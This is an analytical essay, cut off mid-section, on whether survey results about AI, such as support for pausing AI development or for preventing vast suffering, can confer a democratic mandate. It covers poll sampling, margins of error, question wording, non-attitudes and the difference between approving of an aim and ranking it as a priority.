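# Whether stated public preferences can give a democratic mandate for priorities in AI governance

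## The argument from survey results to a mandate

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that control how companies and governments build and use AI. Pollsters regularly ask the public about it, and campaigners, researchers and officials cite the answers when they argue for a policy. Some go beyond saying that the policy is popular and claim that the public has authorised it, so that a government which carries it out acts on a democratic mandate. Whether survey answers can support that claim depends partly on how polls work and partly on the question in political philosophy of how individual opinions become a public decision.

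In September 2026 the news outlet Politico asked Americans about pausing the development of more advanced AI models. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured continued development. Two months later David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and the founder of a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cited that poll and one by the Wall Street Journal in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). He wrote that Americans of all political stripes favour a pause, and that "Congress has a duty to produce one". His argument needs a further premise to get from what Americans favour to what Congress has a duty to do.

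### Terms

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, as opposed to what their choices show. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down but uses a chatbot every day may be acting on a different preference from the one they stated.

Some survey answers express judgements rather than preferences. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said that AI in the United States is developing too quickly. A person can hold that judgement about speed and still want the government not to intervene, and AP-NORC's summary of the results lists no question on whether the government should slow AI down.

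A priority is a claim that one aim should get attention or resources ahead of others when not all can be served. Pollsters use the word more loosely. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that about eight in ten adults polled called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy highly. Respondents could rate every aim highly without ranking any above the others.

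A democratic mandate is the public's authorisation for a government to pursue a particular policy or priority. It is narrower than legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others. A legislature can have the right to pass laws on AI, and so to adopt or reject a pause, without a mandate for any specific law. Claiming a mandate for the pause means also claiming that the public has chosen that policy. Krueger's word "duty" is stronger still, because a duty requires a government to act rather than just permitting it to.

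Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make binding decisions, and in the sociological sense if people believe it has that right. Either can exist without the other, as when most people accept a usurper or despise a properly elected parliament. Surveys bear most directly on the sociological sense. When 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither party can be trusted to do a good job on AI, they expressed a lack of confidence, which is related to a belief about legitimacy but not the same as one. Their answers do not settle whether Congress has the right to legislate. Below, "legitimacy" on its own means the normative sense.

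### Evidence, reason and authorisation

Writers who argue from polls to policy often run three claims together.

1. A survey is evidence of what people want.
2. What people want is a reason for a government to adopt a policy.
3. A survey authorises a government to adopt a policy.

The first claim is empirical, and a badly worded question or a skewed sample can undermine it. The second is ethical and political. One might accept it because people should have a say in what affects them, or because laws that nobody supports tend to fail. The reason that a preference provides can be outweighed, but it exists whether or not anyone conducts a survey. The third claim concerns an act by which some people give power to others. Suppose a homeowner tells a neighbour that she would like her kitchen repainted. The neighbour now has evidence of her wish, and a decorator who hears of it has a reason to offer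 his services, but he may not start painting without her permission.

Vox's August 2023 article *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* moves between the three claims in a few lines. It reports a poll in which 72% of voters wanted AI development slowed, and says policymakers should know what their constituents want, which is the claim about evidence. It adds that this knowledge could embolden policymakers to adopt badly needed policies. That is closer to the claim about reasons, although "badly needed" rests on the dangers of the technology and not on the poll. The passage ends by noting that nobody elected the executives of AI companies. This is a fair point about authority, but the executives' lack of a mandate does not show that a poll of 1,001 people gave one to anybody else.

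Elections complicate the argument because, unlike surveys, they authorise somebody. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, the technology journalist Casey Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that they had a mandate to rein in data centres and frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, called the mandate powerful. Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails on AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reported that some winners took the same view of their own victories.

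A ballot for Congress, however, doesn't record why a voter chose a candidate. Commentators therefore turn back to surveys to support the inference from "voters elected Democrats" to "voters want frontier labs reined in". According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in an NBC News exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Newton also drew on exit polls, from which he took complaints about high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. He presented discontent over AI as an additional theme. The electoral version of the argument therefore has many of the same difficulties as the survey version.

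Ballot measures come closer to a public decision on policy, since voters choose a rule rather than a person. By Krueger's count, 40 of 41 measures on data centres went against the industry. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* responds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. The measures also concerned buildings, so a vote to keep a data centre out of a county is not a vote on how fast a laboratory may train its next model.

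### Ideas from population ethics

Another argument from survey results to priorities draws on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well they live. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) opens with the question of whether a world has improved after forty years. At first it contains 1.5 billion unhappy people and 1 billion happy ones, and later it contains 2 billion unhappy people and 3 billion happy ones.

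Totalism is the view that a population's value lies in its total welfare, and averagism is the view that it lies in average welfare. The overview article *Population Ethics* includes both among five main approaches. If each happy life scores +1 and each unhappy life −1, the total rises from −0.5 billion to +1 billion and the average from −0.2 to +0.2, so totalists and averagists can agree that the world is better. They may disagree if they accept a suffering-happiness asymmetry, the view that suffering counts for more than equally intense happiness. If each unhappy life scores −5 instead, the total falls from −6.5 billion to −7 billion, so totalists must judge that the world has become worse. The average still rises, from −2.6 to −1.4, so averagists must judge that it has become better.

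Another common intuition, which the philosopher Jan Narveson expressed in 1973, is that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. If the extra people in the example would not otherwise have existed, then on this intuition the 2 billion extra happy lives add nothing, while the half-billion extra unhappy lives still count against the change.

These disagreements matter most where populations are enormous. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering so vast that it would far outweigh all the suffering in Earth's history up to now. A future could contain that much suffering even if most of its inhabitants were happy, because a small fraction of a vast population may still be a vast number. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically,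 might accept such a future if the happiness outweighed the suffering, but people with strongly suffering-focused views would reject it.

Some writers use "worst-case outcome" to mean human extinction and others use it to mean vast suffering, so the phrase needs care. Humanity cannot suffer once it is extinct, and Sotala and Gloor allow that some measures might make one outcome less likely and the other more likely.

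### The argument for slowing AI

The policy argument usually appears in a sentence or two. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In surveys, most respondents say that they want AI development slowed.
2. Their answers show what most of the public wants.
3. When most of the public wants a policy, the government has a mandate to pursue it.
4. Therefore the government has a mandate to slow AI development.

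The first two premises concern evidence. Only the third links that evidence to authorisation, and people who use the argument seldom state it. A more modest version replaces "has a mandate" with "has a reason" in the last two lines. It is easier to defend, but it leaves the government free to decide that other reasons are stronger.

"Slowed" also covers several different answers. Respondents may have said that AI moves too fast, that they favour a pause, or that they support a particular bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll of the last kind, on a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence, meaning systems that surpass human cognition. Even a clear answer may not mean what it seems to. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute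 interprets its finding of majority support for a temporary ban over no regulation as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition.

Campaigners sometimes draw an even more specific conclusion. Krueger wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium, which he proposes to enforce by halting production of the chips that companies use to train AI and replacing them with chips that can only run approved models. Someone can favour a pause without endorsing that method or an indefinite term. Krueger also argues for a moratorium on the grounds of danger, pointing to a growing cybersecurity crisis, and he thinks the fate of humanity may be at stake. If he is right about the danger, Congress would have grounds for a pause whatever the polls showed. The numbered argument covers only the part of his case that rests on public opinion.

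### The argument for preventing vast suffering

The second argument comes from the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. The Center is an organisation whose mission is to reduce severe suffering, and its archive lists the essay under the name of Magnus Vinding, with the date 11 December 2022. By worst-case outcomes he means futures with very large numbers of miserable beings, and not extinction. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

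1. People's average preference for a larger happy population over a smaller one weakens as the numbers grow, and eventually reverses.
2. Their average preference for a smaller unhappy population over a larger one strengthens as the numbers grow.
3. So people on average consider it more valuable to prevent a very large unhappy population than to bring about a very large happy one.
4. This asymmetry plausibly persists, and may grow, when populations become astronomically large.
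5. Political institutions that were genuinely representative would reflect people's average preferences in their efforts to shape the long-term future.
6. Therefore such institutions would make it a priority to prevent outcomes with large miserable populations.

The first two premises report the results of an experiment by Caviola and colleagues, and the essay supports them with three other surveys, the largest with 14,866 respondents. The fourth premise is an extrapolation, as Vinding says, because the largest population in the experiment was 10 billion. The participants thought it good to create new happy people, which conflicts with the intuition that adding happy people is neutral, but Vinding's argument does not need that intuition.

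Vinding calls his claim a descriptive one about what democratic institutions would do if they were representative, and he does not assert that existing ones behave that way. He also does not claim that the priority would be right because it is democratic. He is interested in what representative systems imply by the standards of their own ideals, so a reader who rejects suffering-focused ethics could in principle accept the whole argument.

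He adds, however, that preventing worst-case outcomes plausibly has "greater democratic legitimacy and support" than creating a very large happy population, and that people who share the aim may have good reason to pursue it in politics. Whether the aim has more support is an empirical question. If "legitimacy" here means only that more people would accept the aim, the surveys are directly relevant to that too. But if it means a better right to shape binding decisions, the argument needs a premise about how average preferences confer such a right, and the six steps above do not include one.

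The comparison is also narrow, since it sets preventing vast misery against creating vast happiness and leaves out healthcare, defence and preventing extinction. Vinding's stronger conclusion is that representative institutions would make preventing vast misery a priority. His weaker one is that they would at least rank it above creating a huge happy population, which could be true even if both aims were near the bottom of the public's list. The essay also does not discuss AI policy. Applying its conclusion there requires the further premise that AI could cause or prevent suffering on this scale, as Sotala and Gloor argue.

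In a forum discussion headed *the psychology of population ethics*, one of the researchers behind the population study advised caution about accepting lay reactions to such dilemmas or basing policy on them, because most people have never considered the questions and their answers are often inconsistent and sensitive to framing. In the same comment, the researcher defended studying these reactions as worthwhile. The two positions are consistent, because one can treat a survey as evidence of what people think while doubting how strong a reason their views provide for a policy.

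### The steps from answer to mandate

Both arguments have to get through the following steps, though they meet different trouble at each.

1. The answers must express views that respondents actually hold, about the matter in dispute. For the policy argument, that means getting from "too fast" to a wish for government action. For Vinding's, it means getting from ratings of imaginary civilisations to a view about real futures.
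2. Approval must become a ranking. People who favour slowing AI, or preventing misery, must want it ahead of other things that compete for the same money and attention.
3. Many answers must become one. The policy argument counts heads and looks for a majority, while Vinding's takes averages, and an average can describe a position that few individuals hold.
4. Somebody must decide how much weight the worst outcomes get, including outcomes that are very unlikely. The policy argument often relies on fear of extinction and Vinding's on the prospect of vast suffering.
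5. The opinions must be good enough to act on. Respondents might answer differently after they had learned about the subject and discussed it with others, and it is then unclear which answer should count.
6. The resulting public view must authorise a particular body to act. In the United States the voters elected both the new Congress and President Trump, who the Los Angeles Times reports has pushed back against slowing AI development.
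7. The mandate must extend to people who gave no answer. A national poll leaves out foreigners, whom a halt to AI development would also affect, and no poll can reach the future beings whose happiness or misery Vinding's argument is about.

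## What polls on AI policy measure

A pollster decides whom to ask, how to word the question, which answers to offer, how to weight the replies and which results to announce. Any of these decisions can change the percentage that a campaigner later cites. They can also affect whether a poll meets the first requirement for a mandate, that the answers express views people actually hold.

### Four polls and their headline results

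AP-NORC's 64% figure comes from interviews with 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago funded the poll, according to its results document (AP-NORC, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that, besides "too fast", respondents could call the pace of AI about right (27%) or too slow (8%).

A week earlier, from 16 to 18 September, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) names no outside sponsor. It reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but very few want to stop AI completely. Most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Someone who wants both to slow down and to outpace China may not have decided which aim to put first if they conflict.

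The AI Policy Institute wrote and ran its own poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, and names no outside funder. The poll's most prominent result is that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. When asked about government review of advanced models, 65% preferred a required review and 22% preferred a voluntary one.

The fourth poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The consultancy Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology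 is proven safe. It concludes that the public's preference signals "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders".

### Sampling and weighting

NORC takes its respondents from AmeriSpeak, a panel that it recruits by picking home addresses at random. The AI Policy Institute used Cint Exchange, which supplies people who have signed up to online panels. YouGov also relies on volunteers, but compensates by matching them to a model of the adult population. For a University of Massachusetts Lowell poll, *National Survey of American Adults* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026), it interviewed 1,092 people and kept 1,000, matched by gender, age, race and education.

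Random selection protects better against a skewed sample, but the people selected still have to agree to take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) describes a survey about AI in which 5,410 of 5,961 invited panel members responded, a rate of 91%. Counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it, the rate was 3%. The results can still be accurate, because the missing 97% may think much as the others do, but pollsters have to correct for differences between the people who answer and the people who don't.

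Pollsters use weighting to correct for samples that don't match the population. Suppose 60% of the population lack a university degree, but only 30% of the sample do. The pollster counts each non-graduate as 0.6/0.3 = 2 people, and each graduate as 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If 70% of the non-graduates and 50% of the graduates say that AI is developing too fast, weighting raises the overall figure from 56% to 62%.

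Weighting works only for characteristics that somebody has counted, because the pollster needs to know the true share of each group. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), which covers an earlier wave in the same series, takes its targets from a Census Bureau survey and from turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election. No census records how people feel about technology. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with AI than others of the same age, education and politics, weighting on those characteristics won't remove the difference.

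### The margin of error

The margin of error estimates how far a result may stray from the population's true figure because the pollster happened to draw one random sample and not another. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if a pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of them would give a figure within the margin of the true one. Pollsters normally report the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest. With 1,007 respondents it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or about 0.031, which is ±3.1 percentage points.

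The AI Policy Institute reports ±4.2. Weighting probably accounts for the gap, because a weighted sample holds less information than its size suggests. In the example above, 300 people supply 60% of the result. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which they can approximate as

design effect = n × (sum of squared weights)/(sum of weights)²

In the example, the design effect is about 1.43, so the 1,000 interviews are only as precise as about 700 unweighted ones. The margin of error is multiplied by its square root, which raises it from ±3.1 to ±3.7 percentage points.

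The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults for a poll on AI. For a sample of that size, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of ±2.70 percentage points. Multiplying that by the square root of the poll's stated design effect of 1.67 gives ±3.49, close to the ±3.48 the Center reports.

Weighting alone could plausibly explain the AI Policy Institute's margin of error. The design effect would have to be about 1.85, making the sample equivalent to about 544 unweighted interviews. The institute weighted on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. It doesn't state a design effect, so this explanation is an inference. The Lowell poll offers some support, since Cluverius and Castro Cornejo report a margin of ±4.05 for 1,000 respondents, which they say they adjusted for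 weighting and other features of the design.

The same calculation for all four polls gives the following.

| Poll | Respondents | Margin by simple formula | Reported margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | 1.9 |
| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | ±2.2 | ±2.5 | 1.3 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.85 |
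| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.0 |

The margin of error in the last row looks too small. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) says that the firm weighted the sample, but it reports the margin for an unweighted one. With a design effect like AP-NORC's, the margin would be about ±3.0. The difference hardly matters for a finding of 73% against 12%, but it shows that readers can't compare two polls' precision by their published margins alone.

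The margin-of-error formula assumes that participants were chosen at random, but members of volunteer panels choose to take part. For these panels, the margin describes the precision a poll would have if weighting had removed every relevant difference between participants and the population, and nobody can verify from the poll itself whether it did.

Margins of error are also wider for smaller groups. AP-NORC gives ±6.6 percentage points for its 405 independents. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences on AI negligible, citing support for the off switch among 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. Its poll had roughly 350 respondents from each party. With the same design effect, the margin on the difference is about seven points, so the result is compatible with no gap or a gap of twelve points.

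### Wording

The choice of question can affect measured support for an AI policy more than sampling error does. When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, support ranged from 59% to 78%, a 19-point difference that is more than four times the poll's margin of error.

That range partly reflects differences between the policies, not just the wording. The lowest figure is for government testing of models for national security risks, in a question that included critics' argument that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI down. The highest is for mandatory safety standards when the only alternative was no regulation. The AI Policy Institute concedes in the online version of its report that the size of the majority "depends on the question", but points out that oversight won by at least five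 to two every time. So the poll is good evidence that a majority of likely voters prefer some federal oversight to little or none, and weaker evidence for any particular level of support.

The questions that produced the largest majorities included no opposing argument. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed with three statements about keeping AI under control, and between 82% and 86% agreed. Eight other questions each described a proposal and gave an argument from each side, and support ranged from 55% to 71%. The proposals differ, so the gap can't be attributed to question format alone, but survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with any statement put to them. One of the three statements also combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address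 it, so respondents who accepted the first but doubted the second could not say so.

Pollsters have found similar differences in support for a pause. After the open letter of 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a pause using several versions of a question and found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, used a more neutral version. It mentioned "some" technology leaders, where one of YouGov's versions mentioned more than 1,000, and it briefly gave the view of leaders who disagreed. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. The counterargument may not explain the whole difference, because one of YouGov's versions also included a counterargument and still found 60% support. Support exceeded opposition in every version, but only some versions showed a clear majority.

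How a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. In early 2023 Monmouth University introduced AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile machines. But its own poll offered more gradations between good and harm, which may have drawn people away from the middle answer and contributed to the difference.

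Two more recent polls set caution about AI against competition with China. In December 2025, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In March 2026, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether it was a bigger risk to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict regulation that might allow countries like China to lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% were not sure. Even excluding the unsure voters, only 57% were more worried about limited regulation. The second question mentions a possible drawback of strict regulation, whereas few people would oppose "careful" development.

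In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, answers about AI depended on whom the question was about. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% of respondents called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. These answers are compatible, but a campaigner and a technology company could each quote one accurately and leave opposite impressions.

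Bryson Gillette briefed respondents before asking them about AI that exceeds the best humans. It told them that many researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents then rated lists of benefits and risks, and most accepted both: 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to. The briefing helped people understand an unfamiliar question, but the results describe adults who had just read it, which most adults have not.

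### Response options

Several organisations have polled people on the pace of AI and got almost the same headline figure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February. YouGov (2026) found 65% at the end of May, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a figure of about six in ten among registered voters, in a poll about the use of AI.

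The other answers vary more. In the Pew survey, 16% were not sure, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody was recorded as undecided. Its "about right" and "too slow" groups total 35%, compared with 21% in Pew's survey. People without a view may choose "about right" when a survey doesn't offer "not sure", but the surveys were seven months apart and used different panels, so the comparison only suggests this. If it is correct, the 64% is more reliable than the 27% who seemed content with the pace.

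A list of options can also split support for one side of an argument. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). When the AI Policy Institute offered only two choices, 62% preferred standards led by the federal government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. Fox's three government options total 61%, so the two polls found similar support for government and for industry, even though their top answers seem to conflict on whether the public trusts companies to regulate themselves.

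The clearest case concerns data centres. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow data centres but place safety and other requirements on the AI systems in them, 38% chose the identically worded ban. The institute says it split its sample for some questions, showing different respondents different versions, but doesn't say whether it did so here. Even if only half the respondents saw each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points, so chance can't explain a 19-point drop.

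This drop can occur without anyone being confused or changing their mind. Someone who likes regulated data centres best, a ban second and unregulated data centres least would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. It would be a mistake to report either figure as the level of support for a ban without saying which alternative respondents were offered.

### Sponsors and what they report

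Sponsors with a stake in the answer can influence a poll without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute published polls in which more Californians supported the bill than opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which was against the bill, published a poll with the opposite result. The Chamber told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out the orders of state bureaucrats, although the bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The polls measured reactions to very different descriptions of the bill.

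The usual polling safeguards don't detect slanted questions. For example, in 2023 the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov to repeat a set of the institute's questions with identical wording, and the institute reports that the results were close. This is a useful check on its panel, but a slanted question should produce a similar slant in any panel.

Sponsors also choose which results to highlight. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate several approaches to advanced AI separately, so they could support more than one. The approach its slides call "regulation like software" received more support than an immediate pause. The Future of Life Institute's article highlights the pause and the comparison with pharmaceuticals but does not mention the software approach. The institute also published the pollster's full slides, so readers can see what the article left out.

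A sponsor's interest in the subject does not always push results in one direction. The AI Policy Institute played down the majority its own poll found for a temporary ban, and the criticisms above are possible because it publishes every question. News organisations also have an incentive to report striking percentages, which make better headlines than qualified ones. Knowing the sponsor helps a reader see what slant to look for, but the reader still has to check the questions for it.

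### Answers from people without an opinion

Some respondents may have no view for a question to distort, a possibility the political scientist Philip Converse raised in 1964. He examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found that many had switched sides on policy questions, often back and forth, with little sign that they had been persuaded. On one question, about leaving things like electricity and housing to private business, the pattern fitted a population in which a minority held firm views and the rest answered at random. An answer from someone who held no view before the interviewer asked is called a non-attitude.

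George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested for non-attitudes directly in a 1980 study. They asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of respondents offered an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first gave them an easy way to say they had no opinion.

Some questions about AI policy concern real proposals that are almost as unfamiliar to respondents as imaginary laws would be. The AI Policy Institute asked whether Congress should authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that tests AI models. Most respondents probably learned what it was from the question, which described it in a paragraph. Support was 64%. Another 20% were not sure, compared with 9% for the off switch, so many people did choose that option when the subject was obscure. More generally, Quinnipiac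 University (2026) found that 34% of adults felt they knew "just some" about AI and 19% "hardly anything".

People can object to a risk, or to the companies that impose it, without understanding how a model works. Bryson Gillette also found more concern among informed respondents. Of those with high knowledge scores, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This suggests that the worry doesn't come from ignorance, though the scoring method would produce some of the correlation by itself. The score counted correct answers about what AI can already do, including its ability to deceive humans and to resist being shut down, so people who believed that AI was dangerous in these ways scored higher.

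John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of which conflict. They answer a survey question from whatever comes to mind first, which depends on recent news, earlier questions and the wording. Their answers are therefore less stable than firm opinions, but not random. Someone may believe that AI threatens jobs, that it could cure diseases and that China must not get ahead. When asked about careful development, she thinks of jobs. If the question mentions China, she gives a different but equally sincere answer.

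On this account, people have no single underlying answer that a perfect question could uncover, so wording effects are not mainly a sign of bad polling. A pollster could measure the mixture by asking about the same policy in several ways and reporting the spread. The AI Policy Institute's survey partly does this with its eight framings. Rethink Priorities raised a similar concern in 2023, calling for more work to ensure that questions about AI elicit "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

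### What averaging can correct

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro replied to this pessimism in *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans repeatedly over half a century. Answers to more than half showed no significant change, and most of the changes made sense as responses to events or new information. They argued that this was because random errors cancel out. People may change their answers from one interview to the next, but if as many shift in one direction as in the other, the average still reflects the considerations that people hold.

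This reply works if guesses split evenly, but it can fail if the question's wording slants them. Suppose that 60% of respondents have a real opinion on a pause, that 70% of these support it, and that the other 40% of respondents guess. If the guesses split evenly, the poll shows 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62% support, which is too low but still on the correct side of half. Now suppose that only 40% of those with opinions support the pause, and that the wording leads 80% of the guessers to say yes. The poll then shows 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% = 56% support, a majority for a policy that most people with an opinion reject. Interviewing ten times as many people would not help, because averaging only removes errors that point in different directions, and the slanted wording pushes them the same way.

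The polls about the speed of AI fit Page and Shapiro's account. Over about eight months, several organisations using different panels and slightly different questions found that between 60% and 65% of respondents answered "too fast". Random answers would be unlikely to agree so closely, or to fall so far from an even split among the available options. However, the questions were worded similarly, so they could all slant the results in the same direction.

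Results by party and age are less consistent than these totals. The Los Angeles Times reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the YouGov poll four months earlier, the figures were 71% and 66%. The results by age are even less consistent. The AI Policy Institute found concern about AI lowest among voters under 35, at 41%, and highest among those 65 and over, at 73%. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society. The questions differ, and the margins of error for small groups are wide. Still, the evidence that the public is united across party or age is much weaker than the evidence that a majority is uneasy.

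Agreement that AI is moving too fast doesn't mean agreement on policy either. In the polls described so far, support for a pause has been 48%, 51%, about 60% and 64%, depending on the year, the wording and the alternatives offered. People can easily judge from news and daily experience that AI is moving too fast, but whether a pause is the remedy depends on things most respondents have had little reason to consider, such as who would enforce it and for how long.

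### The case against surveys as a method

In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) question whether surveys should be used at all to involve the public in decisions about AI. They reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys on AI and reflected on their own pilot survey in six countries. Fourteen of the papers claimed a representative sample but used the term inconsistently, which Tahaei and colleagues say created an illusion of representation. In 38 papers, the researchers designed the survey without feedback from participants. Tahaei and colleagues also argue that the questions tend to build in Western ideas about ethics and society.

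Only some of these criticisms apply to the four American polls. The polls make claims about one country's adults or voters, and a pollster can define that population and state how the sample compares with it. The objection about Western assumptions would be much stronger against anyone who used these results to say what humanity wants. The complaint about design does apply, because the pollster decides whether respondents can choose regulated data centres or say they are unsure, and the results above show how much the answers depend on those options.

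Tahaei and colleagues recommend that researchers design surveys together with the communities affected. That would help with questions that miss what matters to people, but the people willing to help design a survey are unlikely to be typical of the public. A national sample reaches people who would never attend a meeting about AI. Tahaei and colleagues call for caution in designing and interpreting surveys, not for abandoning them.

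Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which has eight rungs, is important for judging claims that polls give a mandate. Arnstein put attitude surveys on the fourth rung, which she called consultation. On the higher rungs, citizens negotiate with officials or make decisions themselves. Poll respondents do neither, and they have no say in how a sponsor or government uses their answers.

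## Why approval of a policy is not yet a priority

Setting priorities means choosing between aims, but respondents in most polls answer questions about one aim at a time, so they can approve of every aim without deciding which should come first.

### Rating aims separately

According to the Los Angeles Times, AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults gave a high rating to human control of AI, and about eight in ten to protecting workers. About half gave a high rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. These shares show how widely people hold each concern, but not what they would give up for it. If 80% rated human control highly and 80% rated protecting workers highly, at least 60% must have rated both highly, and the published percentages don't show which aim those people would put first.

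Asking people to choose directly between concerns can separate priority from approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy.

People rate many issues as very important on other subjects too. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated 16 issues. The shares calling each issue "very important" to their vote add up to 823%, so the average voter said this of about eight issues.

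The two wishes in the CBS News poll, to slow AI down and to stay ahead of China, could both come true if China slowed down as well. If China refused, the government might have to give one of them up.

Approval ratings are little evidence of how people rank policies. For example, two hypothetical towns each have enough money for only one of three programmes. Every programme has 80% approval in both towns, but the towns could still rank the programmes differently.

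| | Inspecting AI laboratories | Retraining workers | Shortening hospital waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, both towns | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| First choice, Town A | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| First choice, Town B | 60% | 25% | 15% |

An approval poll can't distinguish the two towns. In either one, a campaigner could announce that 80% of residents want AI laboratories inspected, even though nine in ten residents of Town A would rather spend the money on something else.

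Pollsters sometimes try to fix this by mentioning a drawback. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 86% of adults in a Quinnipiac University poll supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. But people who already think AI is moving too fast may see slower development as a benefit. A question about standards that raised taxes or delayed a new medicine would be a harder test.

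### Naming one problem or one institution

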